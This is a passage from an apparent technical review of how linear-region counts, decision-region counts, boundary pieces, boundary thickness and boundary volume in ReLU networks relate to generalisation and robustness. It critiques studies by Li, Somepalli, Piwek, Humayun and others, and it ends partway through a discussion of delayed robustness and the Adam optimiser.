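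In one reinforcement learning study, whether the density of linear regions rose or fell during training depended on the path along which it was measured. Density here means the number of region crossings per unit of length. On HalfCheetah, a task with a running robot, density rose by about 50% along a fixed path taken from the finished policy, which allowed versions of the network to be compared on the same inputs. Density fell along the current policy's path, which changed during training, because the path's length grew proportionally more than the number of crossings.

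By the end of training, paths produced by random actions had about the same region density as the fixed path, so the regions did not concentrate where the finished policy operates. On lines through the origin, the number of crossings stayed close to the number of units throughout training, as Hanin and Rolnick found for image classifiers. Cohan and colleagues conclude that the policies improve mainly through fine adjustment, not by adding many regions along their paths.

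Cohan and colleagues also found that the task alone does not determine the region count. They trained other networks on HalfCheetah by behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to copy the recorded actions of a fully trained policy and all the data are available from the start. These networks did not show the general increase in density, and they had fewer crossings and lower densities than those trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that early experience may shape the regions in reinforcement learning, but a difference in the initial weights could also be responsible.

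Cohan and colleagues did not test whether density predicts performance. They chose network sizes that could all learn the tasks well and did not relate differences in density to differences in reward. Both reward and density along the fixed path rise during training, but any two quantities that grow over time will be correlated.

### Comparing raw counts

Raw region counts from different architectures mostly reflect network size, both before and after training. In the networks that Qi and colleagues trained on Two Moons and Gaussian Quantiles, much of the difference between architectures disappears when each network's count is compared with its own count before training.

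| Units per layer | Dataset | Regions before training | Regions after 100 epochs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Two Moons | 206 | 467 | 2.3 |
| 32 | Two Moons | 1,151 | 1,725 | 1.5 |
| 64 | Two Moons | 4,112 | 7,082 | 1.7 |
| 16 | Gaussian Quantiles | 207 | 436 | 2.1 |
| 32 | Gaussian Quantiles | 1,154 | 2,505 | 2.2 |
| 64 | Gaussian Quantiles | 4,113 | 8,579 | 2.1 |

The final counts differ by a factor of almost 20, but the ratios lie between 1.5 and 2.3. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the count, as expected on a plane. The ratio measures what training added, so it is better than the count for comparison with generalisation when networks differ in size, as they did when Gamba and colleagues widened ResNet18.

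Qi and colleagues also trained networks with a residual connection on 10,000 randomly labelled points. The final region counts were 48, 115 and 98 for widths of 16, 32 and 64, so the widest network no longer had the most regions. A task that a network cannot fit can affect the region count more than a large difference in architecture.

A fair comparison of region counts between datasets would match the networks by training accuracy, not by the number of epochs. After 100 epochs on 1,000 points, the network with 32 units per layer had 1,288 regions for random labels, 1,725 for Two Moons and 2,505 for Gaussian Quantiles. But the count for random labels rose to 2,233 after 1,000 epochs and 3,152 after 50,000, so the low count at 100 epochs doesn't show that memorising takes fewer regions than learning a real pattern.

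The inputs also have to be comparable. The number of regions on a slice depends on the slice's position and length, and datasets differ in the scale, spread and dimension of their inputs. Doubling every pixel value doubles the distance between two images, so a network with unchanged weights may have more regions between them, even though the images contain the same information. A network may have fewer regions on one dataset than on another because it learned a simpler function, because it failed to fit the labels, or because the regions were counted along a shorter path through the input space.

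## The decision boundary: counts of decision regions, boundary pieces and boundary volume

A classifier's accuracy depends only on the label it gives each input, so a network can gain thousands of linear regions without changing any prediction. Counts of decision regions, the connected sets of inputs with the same predicted label, leave out these extra linear regions. They also stay the same when all the scores grow by the same factor, and they are defined for networks with smooth units, which have no linear regions.

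### Decision regions near the double descent peak

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, counted decision regions on planes through three random training images. They chose these planes because they found that decision regions had little structure far from real images. On planes through images with shuffled pixels, for example, their networks gave large areas the same label.

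The fragmentation score is the number of decision regions on a plane, averaged over 1,000 planes. The reproducibility score is the share of points on such planes that two networks give the same label.

They trained ResNet-18s of different widths on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, once with correct labels and once with 20% of the labels wrong. With wrong labels, test error had a low point at width 4, peaked at width 10 and then fell as width increased to the standard 64. Fragmentation peaked sharply near width 10, where reproducibility dropped. Two networks of that width with different initial weights divided the planes quite differently, while two very narrow or two very wide ones divided them in largely the same way.

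In the similar experiment by Gamba and colleagues, the density of linear regions kept rising after test error had started to fall. The number of decision regions came back down, so it tracks test error better among networks wide enough to fit their data. It doesn't show whether a network is wide enough, because the narrowest networks also had few decision regions. With correct labels, the number of decision regions still had a small peak near width 7, although test error showed no pronounced double descent.

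Wrong labels could raise test error because each wrongly labelled training image might need a small region of its own, and nearby test images would fall inside it. Or the network might create many regions that it doesn't need for fitting the data. To find out which, Somepalli and colleagues measured how far they could move from a training image in random directions before the predicted label changed. From width 10 upwards, this distance grew even for the wrongly labelled images while test error fell, so larger regions around wrong labels did not stop the networks from improving. The widest networks also fitted nearly all the wrong labels with fewer regions, which means that most of the fragmentation at the peak was unnecessary for fitting the data.

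According to the supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022), networks of width 10 had learned most of the correct labels but not all of the wrong ones, so width 10 is not exactly the point at which the networks fit every label.

Reproducible decision regions do not always mean higher accuracy. Somepalli and colleagues compared plain stochastic gradient descent with SAM, a method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low training loss. For ResNet-18, SAM raised reproducibility from 83.7% to 87.2% and test accuracy from 95.3% to 95.7%. For a small vision transformer, reproducibility stayed at about 75% and accuracy fell from 75.5% to 74.7%.

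### Counts on lines between training images

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, measured how closely the number of decision regions follows the generalisation gap. They drew a straight line between two random training images, computed the predicted label at 200 evenly spaced points and counted the unbroken runs of one label. Labels that go from cat to dog and back to cat, for example, give a count of three. A network's region count is the average over 100 such lines. Using 200 points per line is enough, since the average in one check was 2.74 with 50 points and 2.78 with either 200 or 500.

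In their main experiment, Li and colleagues trained three image classifiers, ResNet18, EfficientNetB0 and SENet18, on CIFAR-10. They trained each for 200 epochs with all 27 combinations of three learning rates (0.1, 0.01 and 0.001), three batch sizes (256, 512 and 1,024) and three strengths of weight decay (10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷), and averaged the results for each combination over three random seeds. Networks with more decision regions had larger generalisation gaps, with a correlation of 0.98 within each architecture and 0.93 across all three.

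They then repeated the analysis with nine architectures and varied one part of the procedure at a time.

| Procedure | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, lines between training images | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, slices with 2 to 5 dimensions | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, Adam optimiser | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, Adagrad optimiser | 0.87 | 0.99 |
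| CIFAR-10, lines in random directions | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The correlation was at least 0.78 under all of these changes, but each value in the table describes networks of a single architecture. On CIFAR-10 the counts ranged from about 2 to 20, and different architectures covered different parts of that range, so a count of 5 may be high for one architecture and low for another.

Li and colleagues compared the region count with two older measures on ResNet18: how far the weights had moved from their starting values, and the margin by which the correct score exceeded the next highest. Both correlated weakly with the gap. A weakness of both is that they can change when the predicted labels do not. In a network without biases, doubling all the weights in one ReLU layer and halving those in the next changes the distance from the starting weights but not the function. Doubling the last layer's weights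 doubles the margin but leaves every label the same. Neither change affects the number of decision regions.

### How many regions a correct classifier needs

Even a perfect classifier has more than one decision region on most of these lines. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so two random training images have different labels with a probability of 0.9. If the network classifies both correctly, the line between them needs at least two regions when the labels differ and at least one when they match. The average can't be lower than

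0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9.

After training, the ResNet18s had about 3.3 regions on average, 1.4 more than the necessary 1.9. Subtracting 1.9 from every count doesn't change the correlation, but it makes the relative differences larger. For example, a drop from 3.3 to 2.6 removes about a fifth of all the regions but half of the unnecessary ones.

An unnecessary region can be a third class, such as a stretch labelled "frog" between a cat and a truck, or a return to an earlier label. A straight line between two photographs passes through blends of the two, which rarely look like real images, so an odd label in the middle may not cause a mistake on any test image.

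*Neural Expansion* (2026) uses lines that run from a training image to a test image of the same class. In its plots for a fully connected MNIST network, some lines between two images of the digit 6 stayed in one class, while others passed through several. If the network classifies the training image correctly and its prediction never changes along the line, it must also classify the test image correctly. A correlation between test accuracy and the number of regions on such lines would therefore be partly true by definition. Li and colleagues avoid this problem in their main experiment by using training images at both ends of each line.

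### The correlation appears late in training

Li and colleagues also followed the ResNet18s during training. The table shows averages over the 27 settings, with the gap in percentage points.

| Epoch | Correlation | Generalisation gap | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 1.13 |
| 20 | −0.53 | 11.2 | 3.14 |
| 40 | −0.29 | 7.3 | 3.02 |
| 60 | 0.35 | 18.2 | 3.10 |
| 80 | 0.77 | 26.7 | 3.22 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 30.4 | 3.25 |
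| 200 | 0.98 | 31.6 | 3.26 |

At epoch 20, the networks with more regions had smaller generalisation gaps. A likely reason is that networks with low learning rates had not yet fitted their training data, which keeps the gap small. By epoch 100, most networks had probably fitted their data, and the networks with fewer regions now had smaller gaps.

The averages also show that the region count does not follow the gap over time. Between epochs 40 and 200, the gap more than quadrupled, while the number of regions rose by 8%. Someone watching a single network's region count during training would hardly notice that the network had begun to overfit.

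### Learning rate as a common cause

A final gap of 31.6 points means these ResNet18s averaged at most 68% test accuracy. Somepalli and colleagues reached 95.3% with the same architecture and dataset, using random crops and flips of the training images. The main correlation therefore comes from networks that generalise rather badly. The ImageNet experiments did use crops and flips, and their correlations were somewhat lower.

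Larger learning rates and smaller batches both led to fewer regions, and researchers already knew that both tend to improve generalisation. Either could therefore affect both the region count and the generalisation gap without one causing the other. Learning rate is the more likely common cause because it varied by a factor of 100, and batch size by only a factor of 4. Weight decay probably had little influence, since even the strongest setting was a fiftieth of 5 × 10⁻⁴, a common value for CIFAR-10.

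A common cause with three levels can easily produce a correlation of 0.98. Suppose the networks form three groups, one for each learning rate, with average region counts of 2, 3 and 4 and average gaps of 20, 30 and 40 points. Within each group, let the counts vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the gaps with one of 1 point, with no relation between them. The variance between the groups' average counts is 2/3, and the variance within groups adds 0.01. The same proportions hold for the gaps, so the overall correlation is

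0.667 / (0.667 + 0.01) = 0.985.

In this example, the region count does not predict which of two networks with the same learning rate generalises better. Li and colleagues do not report the correlations within each learning rate, so it is unclear whether the real data show the same pattern.

The comparison with older measures is some evidence that the region count is special. The distance of the weights from their starting values presumably also depends on learning rate, yet it predicted generalisation poorly. But a measure can depend on learning rate without rising or falling steadily with it, so learning rate could still be a common cause of both the region count and generalisation.

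Results with data augmentation show more directly that the region count doesn't determine the generalisation gap. When Li and colleagues trained ResNet18 with random crops and flips, the number of regions fell somewhat and the gap fell much more. On a plot of gap against region count, the augmented networks lie below the others, so two networks with the same count can have clearly different gaps. Among the augmented networks, the count and the gap were still highly correlated.

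Mixup trains a network on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels, so it directly controls what the network does on lines between training images. With mixup, ResNet-18 had fewer regions and generalised better, but without the same clear shift. Somepalli and colleagues judged from five example planes that mixup barely changed ResNet-18's regions. But in their own scores, networks trained with and without mixup agreed on 77% of points, compared with 84% for two ordinary networks with different starting weights, which suggests a larger change. Agreement does not measure the number of regions, so both results may be right.

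The most useful experiment would change the number of decision regions while keeping the learning rate fixed. Li and colleagues suggest using region counts to design new regularisers but did not test any. Even a successful regulariser would answer only part of the question. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) distinguishes whether penalising a quantity improves a network from whether lower values go with better generalisation across many trained networks. Li and colleagues' experiments address only the second question.

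### A theorem about learning rate

Li and colleagues also prove that a larger learning rate limits the number of decision regions in a simple case. The network has one hidden layer without biases and output weights fixed at 1 or −1, and the sign of its output gives the label. It is trained with squared error by gradient descent on the whole training set.

Along a line between two images x and x′, each hidden unit switches at most once. A unit that switches is on at one end and off at the other. If A(x) is the number of units that are on at x, there can be at most A(x) + A(x′) switches. With K switches, the output along the line has at most K + 1 straight pieces. Each piece crosses zero at most once, so the label changes at most K + 1 times and there are at most K + 2 decision regions. The number of regions R therefore satisfies

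R(x, x′) ≤ A(x) + A(x′) + 2.

The proof then relates the number of active units to sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the training loss. Sharpness measures how strongly the loss curves in its most curved direction. Changing the weights of an active unit changes the output in proportion to the pixel values, while changing those of an inactive unit has no effect. For the loss on a single image x, the sharpness is exactly A(x)‖x‖². Averaging the loss over N images can reduce this by a factor of up to N, because different images may curve the loss in different directions. If every image has a length ‖x‖ of at least r and Ā is the average number of active units, this gives

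sharpness ≥ r²Ā / N.

The learning rate η enters through the edge of stability, the observation that sharpness tends to settle near 2/η during gradient descent. On a parabola with curvature s, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηs. If s is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, and every step overshoots by more than the last. Li and colleagues assume that the sharpness has the order of magnitude 1/η. Taking it to be exactly 2/η, the average number of active units is at most 2N/(r²η), and the average region count is at most

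4N / (r²η) + 2.

In the theorem this appears as O(N/(r²η)), which leaves out the constants. A larger learning rate lowers the limit.

The limit is far above the measured counts. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 pixel values each. If these values lie between 0 and 1, r² can't exceed 3,072. Even with this most favourable value, the limit is 653 regions at a learning rate of 0.1 and about 65,100 at 0.001, while the ResNet18s averaged 3.3. The limit is also 100 times higher at the lower learning rate, but the counts for all nine architectures on CIFAR-10 stayed within a factor of about 10.

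The factor N causes most of the looseness. Li and colleagues say this factor is unavoidable in the worst case, where N points lie on a line with alternating labels. They conjecture that realistic assumptions about the data could reduce it.

The theorem also describes a different kind of training from their experiments, which used mini-batches and a schedule that gradually lowers the learning rate, usually to nearly zero. It does not cover mini-batches, and its limit becomes infinite as the learning rate η approaches zero. The theorem makes it plausible that a large learning rate reduces the number of regions, but it does not address test error. In an earlier abstract of *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, Li and colleagues mentioned a theoretical link between region counts and a generalisation bound, but they left it out of the 2025 abstract.

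### Counting the flat pieces of the boundary

Two decision boundaries can enclose the same number of regions even if one is smooth and the other jagged. A ReLU network's decision boundary consists of flat pieces, and their number is one measure of how jagged the boundary is. *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (Piwek, Klukowski and Hu, 2023) presents a way to count them exactly.

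Any ReLU network can be written as F − G, where F and G are each the maximum of several affine functions. The method represents every affine function ax + b as a point (a, b). The tent classifier, which answers "yes" when f(x) is above 0.5, makes a small example. Its boundary is where F = G, with

F(x) = max(0, x, 2x − 2) and G(x) = max(0.5, 2x − 1.5).

F gives the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, −2), and G gives (0, 0.5) and (2, −1.5). A string stretched over all five points from above touches (0, 0.5), (1, 0) and (2, −1.5). Each segment that joins a point of F to a point of G corresponds to one piece of the boundary. Both segments here join F to G, so the boundary has two points. Solving 0.5 = x puts the first at x = 0.5, and solving x = 2x − 1.5 puts the second at x = 1.5. With more inputs, the string becomes a surface stretched over points in a higher-dimensional space.

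Piwek and colleagues trained small networks with two hidden layers on two artificial datasets in the plane, a three-by-three grid of Gaussian clusters and a pair of interlocking spirals. They compared ordinary training with training on noisy inputs and with adversarial training. They measured robustness as a percentage score by adding random noise to 2,000 test points. The table gives averages over ten runs.

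| Dataset | Training | Boundary pieces | Linear regions | Test accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | Ordinary | 43 | 190 | 100% | 96.4 |
| Clusters | Noisy inputs | 41 | 216 | 100% | 97.0 |
| Clusters | Adversarial | 36 | 172 | 100% | 97.2 |
| Spirals | Ordinary | 377 | 1,915 | 93.6% | 94.3 |
| Spirals | Noisy inputs | 272 | 1,493 | 99.2% | 98.1 |
| Spirals | Adversarial | 259 | 1,241 | 99.4% | 98.9 |

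On both datasets, networks with fewer boundary pieces were more robust. Piwek and colleagues argue that the boundary is the part of a classifier that should be simple, and that its complexity is largely independent of other measures. The finished networks offer little support for that independence, because the number of boundary pieces was between 18% and 23% of the number of linear regions in all six rows. On the spirals, both counts rank the three training methods in the same order. Only the cluster networks with noisy inputs had fewer boundary pieces but more linear regions than the ordinary ones, and the difference of two pieces is smaller than the variation between runs.

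The two counts differed more during training. Both usually rose, fell and then levelled off, but the number of boundary pieces peaked later and took longer to settle. Without weight decay, both counts levelled off once the network had fitted its data, while the weights kept growing.

Ordinary training sometimes failed to learn the spiral shape at all, which lowered its average accuracy and may have affected its average number of pieces. In one pair of examples where both networks learned it, ordinary training gave 491 pieces and 99.65% accuracy, while adversarial training gave 254 pieces and 100%. Both robust methods also push the boundary away from the training points, which could increase robustness even if the number of pieces stayed the same. Piwek and colleagues note that the count ignores the length and arrangement of the pieces, and that their method is too slow for large networks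 with many inputs.

### A score based on sampled boundary points

Guan and Loew (2020), in *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks*, measured the complexity of the decision boundary in networks with many inputs by sampling points on it. They chose a training example from each of two classes and searched along the line between them for the point where the network gives both classes equal probability. They repeated this with several close neighbours of one of the examples to get a small patch of boundary points. They then used principal component analysis to find the share of the points' variance in each direction. The complexity score is the entropy of these shares, divided by its maximum. It is 0 if all the points lie on a line and 1 if they vary equally in all directions.

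They averaged the score over thousands of patches for two networks trained on breast tumour data and three trained on photos of cats and dogs.

| Dataset | Network | Test accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours | Three small layers with dropout | 97.0% | 0.087 |
| Tumours | One layer of 1,000 units | 92.1% | 0.113 |
| Cats and dogs | Three convolutional layers with dropout | 73.0% | 0.850 |
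| Cats and dogs | One convolutional layer | 62.6% | 0.877 |
| Cats and dogs | No convolutional layers | 58.3% | 0.887 |

In both cases, more accurate networks had lower scores. Guan and Loew report p-values close to zero, but these come from comparing thousands of patches in the same few networks. A score unrelated to accuracy would put two networks in the right order half of the time and three networks one time in six, so it would get both orders right one time in twelve. The networks also differ in architecture and the use of dropout, either of which could explain the differences in accuracy.

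The score doesn't clearly measure how much the boundary bends either. In a space with 30 dimensions, a flat boundary has 29 dimensions. If the sampled points spread evenly across it, the score is log 29 / log 30, or about 0.99, even though a flat boundary is the simplest kind. Guan and Loew point out the opposite problem, that sampled points can lie on a line even when the boundary zigzags between them. They also say that scores are comparable only between networks trained on the same dataset.

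### Boundary thickness

Boundary thickness measures how gradually a network's probabilities change near the decision boundary. In *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020) start from a training image that the network assigns to class i and use an attack to find a nearby image that it assigns to another class j. Along the line between the two images, they measure the length of the stretch where the probability of i exceeds that of j by less than 0.75. The thickness is the average of these lengths.

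For a linear classifier with two classes and weights w, the difference between the probabilities reaches 0.75 when the difference between the scores is log 7, or about 1.95. The thickness is therefore

1.95 / ‖w‖.

Doubling the weights halves the thickness without moving the boundary. Thickness therefore depends on the network's confidence as well as the boundary's position, much as Gamba and colleagues' absolute deviation depends on the scale of the scores.

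Yang and colleagues trained several ResNets, VGGs and a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, with weight decay and with mixup. Boundaries were thinnest without weight decay and thickest with mixup. For every architecture, accuracy on CIFAR10-C, a version of the test set with 15 kinds of corruption such as blur and noise, was also lowest without weight decay and highest with mixup. Mixup trains networks to change their output gradually between images, and weight decay limits the size of the weights, so both can increase thickness by making the network less confident.

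The decision boundary became thinner each time the learning rate was lowered during training. Lowering the learning rate usually raises accuracy on clean test images, so a thinner boundary need not mean lower accuracy on them.

They also varied five settings in adversarial training: the initial learning rate, two penalties on the weights, early stopping, and cutout, which hides part of each training image. Networks with thicker boundaries tended to have a smaller robust generalisation gap, the difference between robust accuracy on training images and on test images. The margin, or distance from the data to the boundary, did not distinguish between these networks. Like the results of Li and colleagues, though, this correlation comes from networks trained with different settings, each of which may affect the boundary and the gap separately.

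### Boundary volume

A jagged boundary also has a larger surface than a smooth one. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimate the size of this surface from the volume of the space close to it. On a plane, a strip reaching a small distance ε either side of a curve of length L has an area of about 2εL. Likewise, in any number of dimensions, the volume within ε of a surface is about 2ε times the size of the surface. Burfitt and colleagues draw 100,000 random points and use a fast attack to check whether the label changes within ε of each. For a fixed ε, the share of points where it does is roughly proportional to the size of the boundary in the sampled region.

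They sampled three parts of the input space: the whole range of possible images, small cubes around the training images, and cubes around boundary points that lie on lines between training images of different classes. In their dropout experiments, they varied the dropout rate in the last hidden layer from 0 to 0.5 and trained ten networks at each rate. They reported only the measurements from the two kinds of cubes, because noise made those over the whole range less informative. The table shows the results for convolutional networks.

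| Dataset and optimiser | Dropout with the highest test accuracy | Dropout with the smallest boundary near training images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, stochastic gradient descent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MNIST, Adam | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Adam | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Adam | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

The boundary near the training images was smallest at or slightly below the best dropout rate. Between the classes, the boundary generally grew as dropout increased, even while accuracy was improving, so a smaller boundary went with better accuracy only near the training images.

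Fully connected networks showed no such regular pattern. On Fashion-MNIST, the boundary near the training images shrank steadily as dropout increased, and accuracy was highest where the boundary between the classes was largest. On MNIST, the boundary between the classes shrank with dropout under one optimiser and grew under the other. Burfitt and colleagues conclude that the best accuracy occurs near a turning point in one of the two measures. This is a weak prediction because a maximum or a minimum in either measure would satisfy it, and noisy curves have several of both.

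Burfitt and colleagues trained all the convolutional networks for longer at higher dropout rates, so training time changed along with dropout. On MNIST with stochastic gradient descent, training lasted 200 epochs without dropout and 450 epochs at a dropout rate of 0.5.

The attack may also distort the measurement. It follows the gradient of the loss, which can be almost zero where a network is very confident, so the attack may miss a boundary within reach. The estimate is therefore a lower limit, and it could be too low by different amounts at different dropout rates if dropout changes how confident the networks are.

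## Region density near the training data and late gains in robustness

In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk report that when training continues long after a network has fitted its training data, region boundaries move away from the training images while robust accuracy rises. They conclude that the network becomes robust because the boundaries move. In December 2026, another team traced both changes to numerical side effects of very long training, and found that stronger attacks remove most of the robustness.

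### Grokking

Grokking is a sudden improvement on new data long after a network has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues described it in *Grokking* (2022), where they trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on tables of arithmetic. One task was division modulo 97, where numbers start again from 0 after 96. For example, 5 divided by 3 is 34, because 3 × 34 = 102, which is 5 more than 97. The network trained on half of the equations and fitted them almost perfectly within 1,000 weight updates. On the other half, it showed little sign of learning until about 100,000 updates and needed nearly a million to become almost perfect.

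Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on images, language and molecules, so grokking isn't limited to arithmetic. Its cause is still disputed. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes a common view that a network first fits the data with its internal features almost unchanged, then slowly reorganises them into a solution that generalises. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) instead gives the root cause as a mismatch between the weights that fit the training data and those that fit the validation data.

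Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk looked for the same delay in robust accuracy. Throughout training, they attacked the test images with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly computes how the loss changes with each pixel and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. Each pixel stays within ε of its original value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In many networks, robust accuracy rose long after test accuracy had levelled off. They call this delayed robustness and regard it as a form of grokking.

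### Estimating local complexity

To relate this delay to the regions, they needed a measure of region density that took little enough compute to use throughout training. They estimate local complexity at a data point x in four steps.

1. Draw P random directions at right angles to each other, and place a point at distance r on either side of x along each one. Most experiments used P = 25 and r = 0.005, which gives a frame of 50 points.
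2. Compute the sum inside every first-layer unit at all the points of the frame. If a unit's sum is positive at some points and negative at others, its boundary cuts the neighbourhood that the frame encloses. Count these units.
3. Pass the frame through the first layer to get 50 new points in the second layer's input space. Count the second-layer units whose sums change sign among these points, and continue in the same way through the remaining layers.
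4. Add up the counts for all the layers, and average the totals over about 1,000 data points.

The three-unit network of Serra and colleagues, which computes relu(4 relu(x) + 2 relu(1 − x) − 3), has boundaries at −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At x = 0.45 with r = 0.1, the frame consists of the points 0.35 and 0.55. Neither first-layer unit switches between these points, but the sum inside the second-layer unit goes from −0.3 at 0.35 to 0.1 at 0.55, so that unit does switch. The local complexity is therefore 1, which correctly counts the single boundary between the points, at 0.5.

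The estimate can be wrong when the frame is large. If x = 0 and r = 0.6, the frame consists of −0.6 and 0.6. The first layer contributes one cut, at 0. The second-layer unit switches off at −0.5 and on again at 0.5, which adds two more cuts. But the sum inside the unit is 0.2 at both points of the frame, so the method misses these two cuts and counts 1 instead of 3. This happens because the method checks only the corners of the frame, and the first layer is not linear between them.

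A small radius reduces this error. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk found that the layers distorted the frame little for r up to 0.014, but that the distortion of larger frames grew almost exponentially with depth. They also compared the estimate with exact region counts from SplineCam at 20 points while an MNIST network trained, and the two followed a similar course. The estimate still counts boundaries instead of regions, and for an MNIST image it covers a random 25 of the 784 dimensions.

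### A fall, a rise and another fall

The main MNIST experiment trained a four-layer fully connected network of width 200 on only 1,000 images for 100,000 updates. Local complexity around the data went through three phases.

Local complexity first fell, as region counts did early in the training of other MNIST networks. This fall depends on the initial weights and disappeared when they were eight times larger. It then rose, generally until the network had fitted its training data. After about 10,000 updates, local complexity fell again, and robust accuracy began to rise at about the same time. A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 also began to gain robust accuracy after about 10,000 updates. By 200,000 updates, its robust accuracy was almost as high as its ordinary test accuracy.

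During the final decrease in local complexity near the training images, it also decreased around random points, so the region boundaries had not simply moved from the images to everywhere else. On a plane through three training images, SplineCam showed that many of them had gathered around the decision boundary, leaving large regions around the images. The team calls this region migration. Late in training, in the network with enlarged initial weights, two windows on the decision boundary contained 88,362 and 123,156 regions, while two windows of the same size away from it contained about 32,000 and 33,000.

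Greater width, greater depth, more training images and larger batches all made the late gain in robustness come earlier. Batch normalisation prevented the gain or greatly delayed it. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk attribute this to batch normalisation pulling region boundaries towards the data, which works against region migration.

They attribute the robustness to the function becoming simpler around the training points. They acknowledge that they have no theory of why the boundaries migrate or why the migration happens so late in training, and that their evidence for it comes from networks trained with the Adam optimiser.

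### Local complexity as an expected density

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, aim to supply some of the missing theory. They measure local complexity as an expected density of the boundaries between linear regions, rather than a count. They add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every bias, which shifts each boundary slightly at random. The density at x is the expected amount of boundary inside a tiny ball around x, divided by the ball's volume. They then average this density over the data to get the local complexity.

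A single unit that computes relu(wx − β) has its boundary at β/w. If ρ is the probability density of the noisy bias, the density of boundaries at x is

|w| ρ(wx).

For w = 2, β = 1 and σ = 0.1, this is about 8 per unit of length at the boundary, x = 0.5, and only about 0.003 at x = 0.7. For a whole network, write zᵢ(x) for the sum inside unit i before subtracting its bias. The local complexity is then approximately

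Σᵢ E[‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ ρᵢ(zᵢ(x))],

counting only units that can affect the output at x. A unit contributes a lot if its sum is steep and close to its threshold. This is essentially Hanin and Rolnick's argument about threshold crossings, applied to the neighbourhood of the data.

Patel and Montúfar then relate local complexity to the dimension of the learned features. Suppose the input moves slightly in every possible direction. The local rank of a layer is the number of independent directions in which its sums respond, averaged over the data. If Rₗ is the local rank of layer l, n₀ the number of inputs, G a limit on how steep the layers are and B = 1/(σ√(2π)), they derive

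local complexity ≤ n₀ B G Σₗ √Rₗ.

A network whose layers respond in few directions therefore can't have a very high local complexity unless it is steep. (The inequality can fail for very wide layers with very few inputs, but not at the sizes tested.) In networks that learned to map one set of random Gaussian values to another, local complexity and local rank both dropped late in training, with a correlation between 0.85 and 0.99, depending on the layer. On MNIST, the local rank behaved less simply.

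Another bound limits total variation, which here means the average slope of the output over the data. Total variation is at most local complexity, plus some terms that are usually small, multiplied by a factor that grows with the steepness of the later layers. If local complexity falls and this factor stays the same, the limit on the average slope falls too.

A low average slope can rule out successful attacks when the network has only one input variable. Suppose the score at a point is above γ and the label changes when the score falls below zero. The score must then drop by more than γ for the label to change within a distance ε. If the data density is at least c everywhere within ε of the point, this drop adds more than cγ to the average slope. An average slope of at most cγ therefore guarantees that the label doesn't change within that distance. The argument fails with hundreds of input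 variables, because a steep drop along one narrow path contributes almost nothing to an average over the data.

Patel and Montúfar trained networks with four layers of 200 units on 1,000 MNIST images. With initial weights twice the usual size, local complexity and average slope fell together late in training, while robust accuracy rose. With weights of the usual size, local complexity still fell and robust accuracy still rose, but the average slope sometimes increased. They attribute the increase to later layers becoming steeper. The bound still holds in those cases, but a flatter function can't explain the gain in robustness when the average slope has increased.

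The theory also suggests why local complexity might fall. For a fixed architecture, Patel and Montúfar bound it by a constant times the Lth power of the size of the weights, where L is the number of layers. In earlier theory for smooth networks, the size of the weights late in training is about (log 1/λ)^(1/L), where λ is the strength of weight decay. Together, these results limit local complexity to the order of log(1/λ), so reducing λ from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ would double the limit. Patel and Montúfar call this result informal because ReLU networks aren't smooth.

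In networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, the bound accounted for about 70% of the variation in final local complexity. The late drop in local complexity came earlier in these networks when weight decay was stronger, but in the deeper MNIST networks of Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, strong weight decay delayed robustness. Patel and Montúfar leave a bound on the generalisation gap to future work.

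### Two side effects of very long training

van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026), in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, propose that PGD fails on these networks because the gradient it follows has become uninformative. They identify two causes, one in the Adam optimiser and one in the calculation of the loss.

Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient, m, and of its square, v. With a learning rate γ, it changes the weight by

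−γ m / (√v + δ),

where δ prevents division by zero. The usual settings are γ = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁸. Once a network fits its training data, its gradients can stay tiny for thousands of updates. Then v shrinks as well, and the factor γ/(√v + δ) can grow to as much as 100,000. Suppose a gradient g then arrives that is far larger than the recent ones. Adam's averages give it a weight of 0.1 in m and 0.001 in v, so m is about 0.1g and √v about 0.03g. The weight moves by about 0.003, almost regardless of how small g is. When this happens to many weights at once, it can disrupt a network that had nearly finished learning.

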